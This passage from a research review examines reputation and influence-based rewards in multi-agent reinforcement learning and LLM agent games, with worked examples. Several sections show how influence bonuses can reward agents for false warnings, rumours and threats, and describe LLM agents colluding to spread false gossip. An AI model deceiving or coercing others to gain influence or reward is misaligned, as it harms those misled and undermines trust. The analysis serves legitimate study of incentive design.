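Other changes were just as damaging. In the setting used in most of the robustness tests, cooperation was 0.82 at T = 1.30. It fell to 0.01 when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. It fell to 0.35 when 10% of the agents ignored reputation and pursued only their own payoffs, and disappeared when 30% did. A rating can influence only an agent whose reward depends on it, so a few neighbours who ignore reputation weaken everyone else's reason to cooperate.

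It is also unclear how much agents gain by learning to rate. At T = 1.30, cooperation reached 0.80 under image scoring, a fixed rule that rates cooperators good and defectors bad, and 0.82 under LR2. At T = 1.37, cooperation reached 0.37 under a more forgiving fixed rule, while under LR2 it reached 0.15 in the usual robustness setting and 0.92 at β = 0.5. The paper concludes that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules, but it does not give the β used for those rules, so the comparison is inconclusive.

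### Cooperation without a reputation bonus

COOPER, the method in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, leaves the payoff unchanged, and agents learn from it alone how to assign and use reputations. As in RepNet, a good reputation is only a means to better treatment, but here the agents have to learn this for themselves.

The experiments mostly use ten agents, which the program pairs at random for 50 steps. In the donation game, an agent that helps its partner loses 0.3, and the partner gains 0.5. In the coin game, two agents of different colours move around a five-by-five grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

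In one experiment, a single COOPER agent joined nine scripted agents in the donation game. The scripted agents helped only those whose reputation was above 0.5. Their own reputations started at 0, so without the COOPER agent they refused one another and never reached the threshold. The COOPER agent learned to help them until its own reputation passed 0.5 and they began to help it in return. It then rated them more highly, its ratings spread through gossip, and the nine started to help one another.

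By a rough calculation, the COOPER agent would not recover this investment without gossip. Each act of help raises the helper's score by 0.25 in the recipient's eyes, so the helper needs three unreturned acts to get past 0.5 with any one partner, and loses 0.9 in total. Two agents meet only five or six times in an episode, which leaves at most three rounds of mutual help, each worth 0.2 to the COOPER agent. Gossip reduces the loss because helping one agent also raises the helper's score with that agent's neighbours. The effect therefore spread quickly when the COOPER agent was at the hub of the network, where it had the most connections.

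Although the nine agents were defectors, each was willing to help a reputable partner, and the COOPER agent became the first. If the nine had refused everybody, the COOPER agent would have lost by helping them and gained nothing in return.

COOPER is also less generous to agents that never retaliate. In a mixed population, it faced two unconditional cooperators, two agents of the kind just described, and five that returned the treatment they last received, as long as their partner's reputation was good enough. It cooperated a little less with the unconditional cooperators than with the others. It did not exploit them fully, because agents that could punish it would have learned of its behaviour through its reputation. Unconditional help can also undermine cooperation more widely. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) summarises evolutionary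 models in which artificial agents that help everyone lead the simulated humans to defect, while agents that help only those in good standing promote cooperation.

COOPER performs worse when every agent uses it and all of them learn from scratch. In the donation game, ten agents cooperated 73% of the time on a network where a few agents have most of the connections. With the same amount of training, 30 agents cooperated 40% of the time and 60 agents 34%, perhaps because gossip takes longer to cross a larger network. When ten agents could distort the ratings they passed on, cooperation fell to 47%. The gain in the coin game was only moderate.

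The agents' ratings of one another seem to record whose turn it is to receive help, and carry little information about who has behaved well. On a fully connected network, an agent that had just helped a partner lowered its rating of that partner by about 1, and an agent that had just refused raised it by about 1. Two agents whose ratings of each other start at 0 therefore help each other, then both refuse, then help each other again. Each earns an average of 0.1 per round, half of what constant cooperation would bring.

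The paper argues that this arrangement is stable because an agent that breaks the pattern earns less. In its own example, however, an agent that refuses when it should help receives 0.5 and then loses 0.3 in the next round, for a total of 0.2, the same as if it had kept to the pattern. With COOPER's discount factor of 0.99, refusing is very slightly better because the gain comes first.

### Does LR2 punish cooperators with good reputations?

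The COOPER paper argues that LR2 gives agents a perverse incentive. Suppose one agent helps another in the donation game and gets nothing back, for a payoff of -0.3. With β = 0.5, LR2 turns this into a reward of -0.15 if the agent's reputation is 0 and -0.3 if its reputation is 1, so a perfect reputation doubles the penalty. Early in training, when few agents cooperate, this could discourage the behaviour that earns a good reputation.

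The arithmetic is right, but LR2 scales gains in the same way, as the COOPER paper acknowledges. If both agents help, each has a payoff of 0.2, which becomes a reward of 0.1 at reputation 0 and 0.2 at reputation 1. Which effect matters more depends on how often help is returned. An agent that helps a partner who helps back with probability p can expect a payoff of 0.5p - 0.3. This is positive when p is above 0.6, so a better reputation raises the agent's expected reward above that threshold and lowers it below. The criticism therefore applies only until cooperation becomes common.

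If helping costs only 0.1, the turning point falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which may explain why LR2 performs better when the dilemma is milder. The main self-play comparison of LR2 and COOPER uses a cost of 0.1 because LR2 performed poorly in harder games, but COOPER still did better. COOPER also outperformed the methods it was compared with at a cost of 0.3, according to an appendix.

These comparisons don't establish that scaling losses limits LR2. COOPER's reputations run from -1 to 1, while LR2's originally ran from 0 to 1. On COOPER's scale, an agent with the worst reputation has its payoff multiplied by 0, so it has nothing to learn from, whereas in the original version it would keep half its payoff. In LR2's own experiments, agents reached 98% cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where they also lost 0.3 when their cooperation wasn't returned, although they played with the same four neighbours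 throughout. A more direct test, which neither paper reports, would scale only the gains.

### Reputation among language models

Language models can play the same kinds of game without further training. Their objective is then an instruction in the prompt, and their reputations can be written descriptions as well as numbers. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one such system, RepuNet (unrelated to RepNet). They ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini and described some as prosocial and others as self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of itself, each with a score from -1 to 1. It could also gossip, and it decided whether to keep the partner as a contact.

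The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which one side could break a promise about sharing the proceeds. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
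| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputation | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Removing gossip made little difference. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it can't have done much to warn agents about bad partners. Removing reputation mattered far more. Agents may have cooperated to protect their reputations, or written assessments may have helped them find better partners. Writing about its own character may also simply prompt a model to act well. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the version without reputation removes the assessments of self and partner together.

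In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by telling every agent to maximise its own long-term return. They noted that earlier work, including RepuNet, had started with some altruistic agents. Their main test was a donation game in which no two agents met more than once, so agents could not repay favours directly. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

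In this game, a donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c now and raises it by b one round later if others help only those in good standing, so helping is worthwhile when the discounted benefit, γb, is at least c. If everyone knows when the game will end, nobody has a reason to help in the last round. Helping in the round before then goes unrewarded, and the same reasoning rules out helping in every earlier round. Even without a known end, universal refusal remains an equilibrium, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

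Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, four of them reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the game without a known end, the four reasoning models never helped when there was no gossip. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, Kimi-K2 73% and Qwen3 69%. Among the ordinary chat models, the rate of helping rose with gossip from 36% to 99% for GPT-4o mini and from 8% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are averages over five runs, and the figures for Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Gemini have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

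When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some of the chat models went on helping. The reasoning models also helped more when Zhu and colleagues raised the discount factor. This is better evidence than RepuNet's that some agents treat a good reputation as a means to an end, because the reasoning models had the same selfish instruction throughout and helped mainly when a reputation could benefit them. The prompts could include an explanation of the game's equilibria, which might have led the models to cooperate, but Zhu and colleagues found that it helped some weaker models and was not the main cause of cooperation.

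They also added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than the two colluders. Agents running on the more capable models compared the gossip with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping agents that kept refusing.

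## What happens when changing others' actions is itself rewarded?

An agent that looks after its reputation influences its peers to get something from them. The bonus that Jaques and colleagues designed instead rewards the influence itself. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that the bonus does this whether or not the influence benefits the agent or its targets.

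### How the bonus works

Suppose A has just acted, and we want to know how much difference this made to B. A imagines the other actions it could have taken in the same situation and predicts how B would have responded to each. It then averages these responses, weighting each imagined action by the probability that A would have chosen it. The average describes how B behaves from the point of view of someone who cannot see what A does. A's bonus is the gap between B's response to the real action and this average, added up over all peers:

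$$c_A = \sum_{j \neq A} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_A, s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} p(a_j \mid \tilde a, s_j)\,p(\tilde a \mid s_j)\Big]$$

Here a_A is A's real action, ã is any action A might have taken, a_j is the action of peer j, and s_j is what that peer can observe. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each possible response, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the response's probability given A's real action. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the environment, c is the bonus, and the designer chooses the weights α and β.

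Suppose B accepts with probability 0.9 if A does X and 0.1 if A does Y. If A chooses X and Y equally often, B's average acceptance probability is 0.5, and X earns A a bonus of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. Y earns the same bonus, because the bonus doesn't depend on which way A moves B. The table shows what happens when A chooses X and Y in other proportions.

| How often A does X | B's average acceptance | Bonus for X | Bonus for Y | A's average bonus |
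|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | (A never does Y) | 0 |

Unlike an ordinary reward, the bonus for an action depends on how often A takes it. When A does X nine times out of ten, B's average response is already close to its response to X, so the rare act Y earns about fifty times as much as X. If A always does X, it earns no bonus, even though B would still respond differently to Y.

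The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much we learn about one action from knowing the other. Jaques and colleagues derive this by averaging the bonus over A's own choices:

$$I(a_A; a_B \mid s) = \sum_{a_A} p(a_A \mid s)\, D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_B \mid a_A, s)\,\big\|\,p(a_B \mid s)\,\big]$$

With these response probabilities, A maximises its average bonus by doing X and Y equally often. The average could be higher if B's choice depended more on what A does. If B always accepted after X and never after Y, the average could reach ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for a peer with two options.

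The same calculation applies to A's false rumour that B's grain is damp. C buys with probability 0.8 if A stays silent and 0.1 if A spreads the rumour. If A spreads it half the time, it earns 0.293 for each lie and 0.258 for each silence. A earns a bonus for staying silent because it could have lied, and this bonus disappears too if A stops lying altogether.

Jaques and colleagues also tried other measures of the gap and found that the choice made little difference to the results. One of them, pointwise mutual information, depends only on the action B actually takes. If A chooses evenly and does X, it earns 0.588 when B accepts and loses 1.609 when B refuses. The average is still 0.368, but A is now penalised whenever B does something that A's action had made less likely.

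### Three experiments in two games

Jaques and colleagues used two games in which five agents move around a grid, see only part of it, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Agents can also give up 1 reward to make another agent lose 50. Both games are social dilemmas because each agent can gain by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to the others.

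In the first experiment, only some of the agents, the influencers, could earn the bonus. They acted first, the others saw what they did, and the program calculated the bonus from the others' actual policies. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting also gave a bonus to the agents being influenced. To separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing others' actions, Jaques and colleagues trained comparison agents that could see one another's actions but received no bonus. Seeing the actions helped, and the bonus eventually led to significantly higher total reward in both games.

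The second experiment added a message channel. At each step, every agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it at the next step. Each agent had one policy for its messages and another for its actions. Only the message policy received the bonus for changing other agents' actions. In Cleanup, the message policy worked best when the bonus was its only reward.

In the third experiment, agents no longer had access to one another's policies. Each learned a model of the others by watching their actions, and used it to estimate its influence. Because the agents estimated their influence on what a peer would do one step later, every agent could influence every other. An agent earned the bonus only for peers it could see, since its predictions about the rest were less reliable. Jaques and colleagues note that this might encourage agents to stay close together.

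The table gives each group's final total reward. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalises an agent when its rewards differ too much from the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learners, no bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
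| Influence estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than the standard learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model did better than inequity aversion in Cleanup and worse in Harvest, while the other two versions did the reverse. The claim to have surpassed earlier work therefore holds for each game, but not for the same version in both. These results don't show which version a designer should use in a new game.

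The scores come from the best settings that a random search found, with five runs each. The best weight on the bonus varied from about 0.15 for actions in Cleanup to 4.8 for messages in Harvest, so the method needs tuning for each game. The influence agents kept their advantage when Jaques and colleagues plotted the five best settings instead of only the best.

Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, as earlier work had done. Such an agent makes it easier for the others to preserve the stock, which raises the total reward without any cooperation. They also checked the result by weighting the total by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher.

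### What the influencers learned to do

In one Cleanup run that Jaques and colleagues examined closely, only one agent, the influencer, received the bonus. The others wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still and moved only to go after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see the apple, could infer from this movement that there was one, and changed its plans. When the influencer didn't head for the apple patch, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared.

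The influencer had in effect turned its own movement into a yes-or-no signal, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the waggle dance of bees. A purely selfish agent has some reason to keep quiet about an apple, since apples are scarce and another agent may get there first, but the bonus gave the influencer a reason to reveal it. Jaques and colleagues saw similar signalling in Harvest. But they looked for these cases among their highest-scoring runs, so we don't know how often influencers behave this way.

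They also built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box. The other can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. After training, standard learners never opened it. Agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and their bonus jumped when the box opened.

The test confirms that the bonus changes behaviour, but the most influential act available also happened to be kind. If the agent had been able to lock a free peer in the box, doing so would probably have changed the peer's behaviour too, and the bonus would not have penalised it.

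### Must an influential message be useful to the listener?

Jaques and colleagues argue that the risk of non-cooperative influence, which they concede for actions, does not arise with messages. Their argument has four steps:

1. A message has no effect unless the listener responds to it, and nothing forces the listener to respond.
2. The listener's actions are trained only on its reward from the environment, so it learns to respond to a message only if this helps it earn more.
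3. The sender earns the bonus only when the listener responds.
4. To earn the bonus, the sender must therefore provide information that is useful to the listener.

The agents' behaviour fits this account. Senders with the bonus matched symbols to their own actions more consistently than senders without it. There was almost no sign that messages affected what listeners did without the bonus, while with it messages and actions were closely related, but only at moments of high influence. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners paid attention only when a message was worth acting on.

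They also compared influence with earnings across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more from the environment, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument predicts this, but the evidence is limited because agents that learned well in general may have been better at both picking apples and reading messages. Showing that listening caused the higher earnings would require blocking or scrambling the messages to trained listeners and checking whether they earned less.

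Jaques and colleagues add the condition that the agents meet repeatedly. They argue that unreliable messages offer no advantage because a sender that lies would lose its influence over time, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in one-off encounters.

Even repeated meetings don't guarantee honesty, as a variation on the grain market shows. Suppose B's grain is damp 30% of the time. C gains 0.5 by buying sound grain and loses 0.5 by buying damp grain. C can't tell them apart, but A can, and tells C "sound" or "damp" before each sale. The table compares an honest A with one that also calls sound grain damp two times in seven.

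| | Honest A | A with some false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| How often A says "damp" | 30% | 50% |
| Share of warnings that are true | 100% | 60% |
| C's average gain if it believes A | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C's average gain if it ignores A and always buys | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A's average influence bonus | 0.611 | 0.693 |

C does better by believing the unreliable A than by ignoring it, so A keeps its influence. The lies increase A's bonus because they make its two messages equally frequent, which maximises mutual information. All the premises of the argument hold here, and A's messages are useful to C, though less useful than honest ones would be. A sender with a stake in C's earnings would have a reason to stop lying, but the message policy that did best in Cleanup was rewarded only for influence.

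Threats are another difficulty. Suppose A tells B that it will spread the rumour unless B sells at a low price. If A usually carries out its threats, B earns more by giving in than by ignoring the message. The message is therefore useful to B in the sense the argument requires, which compares a listener that responds with one that does not. B would still be better off if A had never come to the market, but the argument leaves out that possibility because the sender is present in both cases.

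The argument also doesn't apply to the agents that scored best in either game. In Cleanup, these agents used a learned model to estimate the influence of their actions, and in Harvest, they were rewarded for influencing others' actions directly. A peer can't always ignore an action, particularly one that blocks its path or fines it 50.

### Separating influence from its value

Later researchers have tried to reward influence according to what it achieves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, studied teams that share a reward but receive it only rarely, so that agents may never find it by trial and error. Instead of B's choice of action, they looked at what happens to B next. Their simpler bonus, called EITI, is

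$$\ln \frac{p(s_B' \mid s_A, a_A, s_B, a_B)}{p(s_B' \mid s_B, a_B)}$$

where s_A and s_B are the agents' present states and s_B' is B's next state. The bonus is positive when A's state and action made B's next state more likely than it would otherwise have been. The other bonus, EDTI, also considers what that next state is worth:

$$u_B + \gamma\Big(1 - \frac{p(s_B' \mid s_B, a_B)}{p(s_B' \mid s_A, a_A, s_B, a_B)}\Big)V_B(s')$$

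Here u_B is a curiosity reward that B receives for reaching unfamiliar states, γ is the discount factor, and V_B(s') is the reward B can expect from the new situation onwards.

Suppose a door opens only while A stands on a switch, and A is there for 10% of B's attempts to get through. When A is on the switch and B passes, EITI gives A a reward of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. EDTI instead gives A the value of B's new situation multiplied by 0.9 and the discount factor. If the room beyond is empty and B no longer gets a curiosity reward for entering it, EDTI gives A nothing, while EITI still gives 2.30.

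Wang and colleagues tested this difference in a maze where one switch opens three doors and only one room contains a reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, EITI still treated all three doors alike. EDTI singled out the interactions that led to the reward, and its agents performed better. EITI did better when every interaction led towards the reward. EDTI takes longer to become reliable because it also has to learn how much reward B can expect.

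It also requires more information, because each agent needs the others' rewards and value estimates during training. This is reasonable for a team with a common goal, but Jaques and colleagues had designed their learned-model version to avoid it.

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combined these ideas in a general formula. If we write w_1, w_2 and w_3 for the weights, agent A's bonus is

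$$\sum_{k \neq A}\big[\,w_1\,PI_{A\to k} + w_2\,PI_{A\to k}\,r_k + w_3\,VI_{A\to k}\,\big]$$

PI is A's influence on what peer k does, r_k is the reward k receives, and VI is the change A causes in k's estimate of its own future reward. The w_1 term is essentially the original influence bonus, and the w_3 term resembles EDTI. The new w_2 term gives A a share of k's gains and losses, in proportion to A's influence. If A's influence on B is 0.588 and B then loses 0.5, this term reduces A's reward by 0.294 times w_2.

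The formula's rewards can include curiosity, so A can also earn reward by steering its peers towards unfamiliar situations. Kölle and colleagues let agents influence one another through messages, and report that agents with the new bonus outperformed those without it. They tested the bonus in a single environment, where misleading rewards can lead agents to stop exploring.

Their method also changes the comparison used to measure influence. It averages with equal weight over all the messages that A could have sent but did not, regardless of how often A usually sends each one. If X and Y in the first example were messages, X would earn 1.758 nats under the original measure, however often A sent it. A would no longer earn extra for sending a rare message. In the grain market, false warnings would no longer increase A's bonus, but nothing would discourage them either.

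### Delayed and harmful influence

In *MAGIC*, the most detailed recent test, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier bonuses often miss delayed effects and can reward harmful ones. In their example, agents hunt prey together. One hunter steps aside, which has no immediate effect but lets a teammate reach a better position later. Another hunter gets in a teammate's way, which greatly changes the teammate's route and spoils the hunt.

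To capture delayed effects, MAGIC replaces an agent's action with up to 64 alternatives and uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next three steps after each one. It measures how far the teammates' predicted situations differ from those that follow the real action. It then multiplies this score by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate rises with the team's advantage, which is how much better the step turned out for the team than expected.

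The gate reduces the bonus for harmful influence but never turns it into a penalty. With the settings in the main experiments, the gate is 0.5 for a step of average advantage, 0.27 for a step one standard deviation below average, and 0.12 for a step two standard deviations below. An agent therefore still earns a small bonus when it badly disrupts its team, and must rely on the ordinary team reward to learn that disrupting the team was a mistake.

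Yu and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured how often the team won on three maps of StarCraft, a video game in which the agents control units in battle. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Version | Average share of battles won |
|---|---|
| No influence bonus | 75.6% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 82.5% |
| Three steps ahead, without gate | 84.4% |
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 88.8% |

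Rewarding influence of any kind raised the win rate by 8.8 percentage points, and adding the gate raised it by another 4.4. In a team with a common goal, then, rewarding influence seems useful even if the bonus ignores whether the influence helps. The ordinary reward presumably corrects the worst mistakes, since every agent receives less of it when the team loses.

The result depends on how well the agents can predict their influence. When Yu and colleagues extended the forecast to ten steps, the model could no longer distinguish large effects from small ones, and the win rate fell to 68.2%, lower than with no bonus. The bonus can therefore hurt performance when agents misjudge their influence, because they learn from a misleading reward.

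### Where the method stands

Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both compared their own methods with the original influence reward. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, two agents had to help each other through a door by standing on switches. Agents trained with five of the methods learned to do this, but agents trained with the influence reward did not, even with a curiosity bonus added. One likely reason is that a switch changes what a peer's steps can achieve more than which steps it chooses. Yu and colleagues report that MAGIC did better than the earlier methods in three simulated movement tasks.

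These comparisons come from designers of competing methods, who had less reason to tune the older method than their own. Neither team repeated the experiments in Cleanup and Harvest, so we can't tell from their results whether the original scores are reproducible.

Some methods now combine influence with other measures. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines a vehicle's influence on another's next action with the value of that action to the team, aiming to make helpful actions more likely and harmful ones less likely. Other newer methods focus on influence over the shared environment rather than over peers. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' efforts on the same key parts of the environment. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its bonus on how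 much an agent's action changes the parts it directly affects, compared with the agent's usual behaviour.

The methods that weigh influence by its value to the team need a team reward, which the traders in the grain market do not have. If A's gate depended on A's own advantage instead, the rumour about B's damp grain would pass, because it makes A more likely to buy cheaply. The gate would block the rumour only if it accounted for B's and C's earnings.

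## What happens when an agent is rewarded for what others believe?

An influence bonus that counts actions gives A no reward for a rumour that changes C's opinion of B but not what C does. To reward A for that change, a designer has to include C's belief in A's objective. One way to do this, from planning theory, is to treat other agents' beliefs as part of the state of the world. Economists also include others' beliefs in an agent's objective, to describe guilt, gratitude and the wish to look good. More recently, researchers have trained language models by rewarding messages that change listeners' beliefs.

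### Other agents' beliefs as part of the state

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the partially observable Markov decision process so that the state includes other agents as well as physical facts. In the grain market, this interactive state would contain the condition of B's grain and a model of C. The model consists of what C has observed so far, how C's observations depend on the world, and how C turns observations into actions. A simple model assumes that C picks each action with a fixed probability. A richer one gives C beliefs and preferences and assumes that C chooses rationally based on them.

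A's reward can depend on any part of this larger state. For example, a designer could write

$$R_A = \text{money earned} + \lambda\,\big[\,1 - \text{C's probability that B's grain is sound}\,\big]$$

A is an ordinary buyer if λ is 0, but if λ is positive, A gains whenever C's opinion of B's grain falls. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical state will matter.

Two further assumptions are meant to preserve the agents' autonomy. The first is that A's actions cannot directly change C's model, which rules out "mind control". A can therefore change C's opinion only by changing something that C will observe. The second is that A cannot directly observe C's model, so it has to estimate how C will react.

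Suppose B's grain is sound and A knows it, while C initially gives "sound" a probability of 0.5. C tests a handful with a method that is right 85% of the time, and A sees C do the test but not the result. From A's point of view, there is an 85% chance that C now gives "sound" a probability of 0.85, and a 15% chance that C gives it 0.15. After a second test, there is a 72% chance that C's probability is 0.97, a 26% chance that it is 0.5, and a 2% chance that it is 0.03. A therefore has a probability distribution over C's probabilities. If A misjudges the test or the way C reasons, it will plan for changes of opinion that never happen.

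RepNet's estimates are much simpler, since each image is a single number. Rens and colleagues' formula for updating an image uses the planning agent's own estimates of everybody's state, habits and impacts, but has no term for what the holder of the image can see. A RepNet agent therefore can't plan to hide a misdeed from B, or to save a good deed for when B is watching. An interactive agent can do both, because B's opinion changes only through what B observes.

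### Beliefs about beliefs and their cost

If A and C model each other, A needs beliefs about C's beliefs about A, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem manageable by limiting this nesting to a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the actions of others as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and a level-2 agent can also model level-1 agents.

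The level A needs depends on the belief it wants to change. A needs only level 1 to make C think that the grain is damp, since this is a belief about the world. A needs level 2 to make C think that A is honest, because C must have a model of A before A can try to improve that model. C needs level 3 to suspect that A does good deeds only for show.

If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a problem at level l amounts to solving on the order of M^l ordinary partially observable problems. With ten models, that is about 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even one such problem is very hard over a long horizon, and over an infinite horizon no algorithm can solve every case. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces part of the computation by sampling the possible beliefs at each level. That alone does not reduce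 the number of policies an agent must compare, so the method also samples the likely observations when the agent looks ahead, which eases this second problem substantially but not completely.

The cut-off also limits how well an agent can manage its image. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent may fail to predict an opponent who reasons at a higher level. For example, a level-2 buyer can work out which actions would impress a seller who takes them at face value, but it cannot represent a seller who has worked out why the buyer chose those actions.

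### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In traditional game theory, a player's payoff depends only on how the game ends. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, introduced games in which it also depends on what the players believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey the field that grew out of this work. One of their examples is a traveller who feels guilty if a taxi driver gets a smaller tip than he expected. If she has M in her wallet, gives t, and the driver expects τ, her utility is

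$$(M - t) - \theta \max(\tau - t,\, 0)$$

where θ measures how strongly she feels guilt. Suppose the driver expects 3 and θ is 2. A tip of 3 costs her 3, while giving nothing costs her 6 in guilt, so she gives exactly what he expects. If θ is 0.5, giving nothing costs her only 1.5, and she keeps her money. Since she cannot see what the driver expects, her choice depends on her belief about his belief.

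Payoffs of this kind can make it impossible to find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last choice, as one can in a traditional game where players move in turn and see every move. The method fails if the last player cares about the intentions behind earlier moves. In another example adapted from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, A can settle for a division that gives B 5, or hand B all the grain. If A hands it over, B either keeps most of it, so that B gets 9 and A gets 1, or gives most of it back, so that A gets 9 and B gets 1. B wants to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

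If A expected B to take the grain, handing it over was generous, and B wants to give it back. If A expected B to give it back, handing it over was selfish, and B wants to take it. So if B settles on either action and A foresees it, B wants to do the other. The only stable arrangement is for B to choose at random and for A to expect this. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula, with B's sensitivity to kindness set to 1, B has to take the grain three times in four.

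Beliefs can also sustain an outcome that both players would otherwise avoid. The survey describes a couple who would like to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other boxing. If each expects the other to be spiteful, there is an equilibrium in which they go to different places, each giving up some pleasure so that the other loses more.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what others will learn after the game. In a model of conformity by the economist Douglas Bernheim, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg simplify, people differ in how bright they like their clothes, on a scale from 0 to 2, and want others to think that their taste is the fashionable 1. If nobody ever learns anyone's true taste, everyone may dress at 1, because observers would take any other choice as a sign of an extreme taste. If true tastes come out later, clothes no longer affect anybody's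 opinion, and people wear what they like. Information that arrives after the last move cannot change behaviour in a traditional game, but when an agent's objective depends on others' beliefs, a designer can change what it does by announcing that the facts will become public, without attaching a penalty.

The general form of the theory is hard to use. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) describe it as abstract, with players who have infinite hierarchies of beliefs, and say it offers little guidance on how to model a particular motive. The survey mostly avoids the hierarchies by letting utility depend only on beliefs about behaviour and personal traits, which are enough to model esteem.

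### A good deed as a signal

Suppose half of all buyers are good, meaning that they pay their debts after the harvest, and half are bad. Buyer A knows its own type, but B does not. A's payoff is λ times the probability B assigns to A being good, minus a penalty if A spends an evening mending B's fence. The penalty is 0.2 for a good buyer and 0.6 for a bad one, perhaps because good buyers enjoy helping.

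In equilibrium, each type does what is best for it given how B interprets actions, and B's interpretation follows by Bayes' rule from what the types actually do.

If only good buyers mend the fence, B is certain that a buyer who mends it is good and one who does not is bad. Mending the fence then raises A's payoff from esteem by λ. A good buyer is willing to mend it if λ is at least 0.2, and a bad buyer is willing to leave it unmended if λ is at most 0.6. When λ is between these values, B can tell whether the buyer is good by whether they mend the fence.

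When λ is above 0.6, bad buyers would imitate the good ones if a deed still brought full esteem. But if they all did, B's belief after a deed would be only 0.5, which may be too low to make the deed worthwhile. In that case, only some imitate, just enough to leave bad buyers indifferent between acting and not acting. If a share q of bad buyers acts, B's belief after a deed is 1/(1 + q), and indifference requires λ/(1 + q) = 0.6. At λ = 1, this gives q = 2/3 and a belief of 0.6. Once λ reaches 1.2, every buyer can mend the fence, and B then learns nothing from the deed. They keep doing it because B would assume that a buyer who stopped was bad.

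| Weight on esteem, λ | Good buyers who act | Bad buyers who act | B's belief after a deed | B's average belief | Average cost per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All | None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | All | 1 in 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | All | 2 in 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | All | All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The more buyers care about esteem, the more they spend on it and the less B learns. Good buyers benefit from the option to mend fences only when λ is between 0.4 and 0.8. If nobody had that option, every buyer would have esteem worth 0.5λ. At λ = 1, a good buyer ends up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 0.5.

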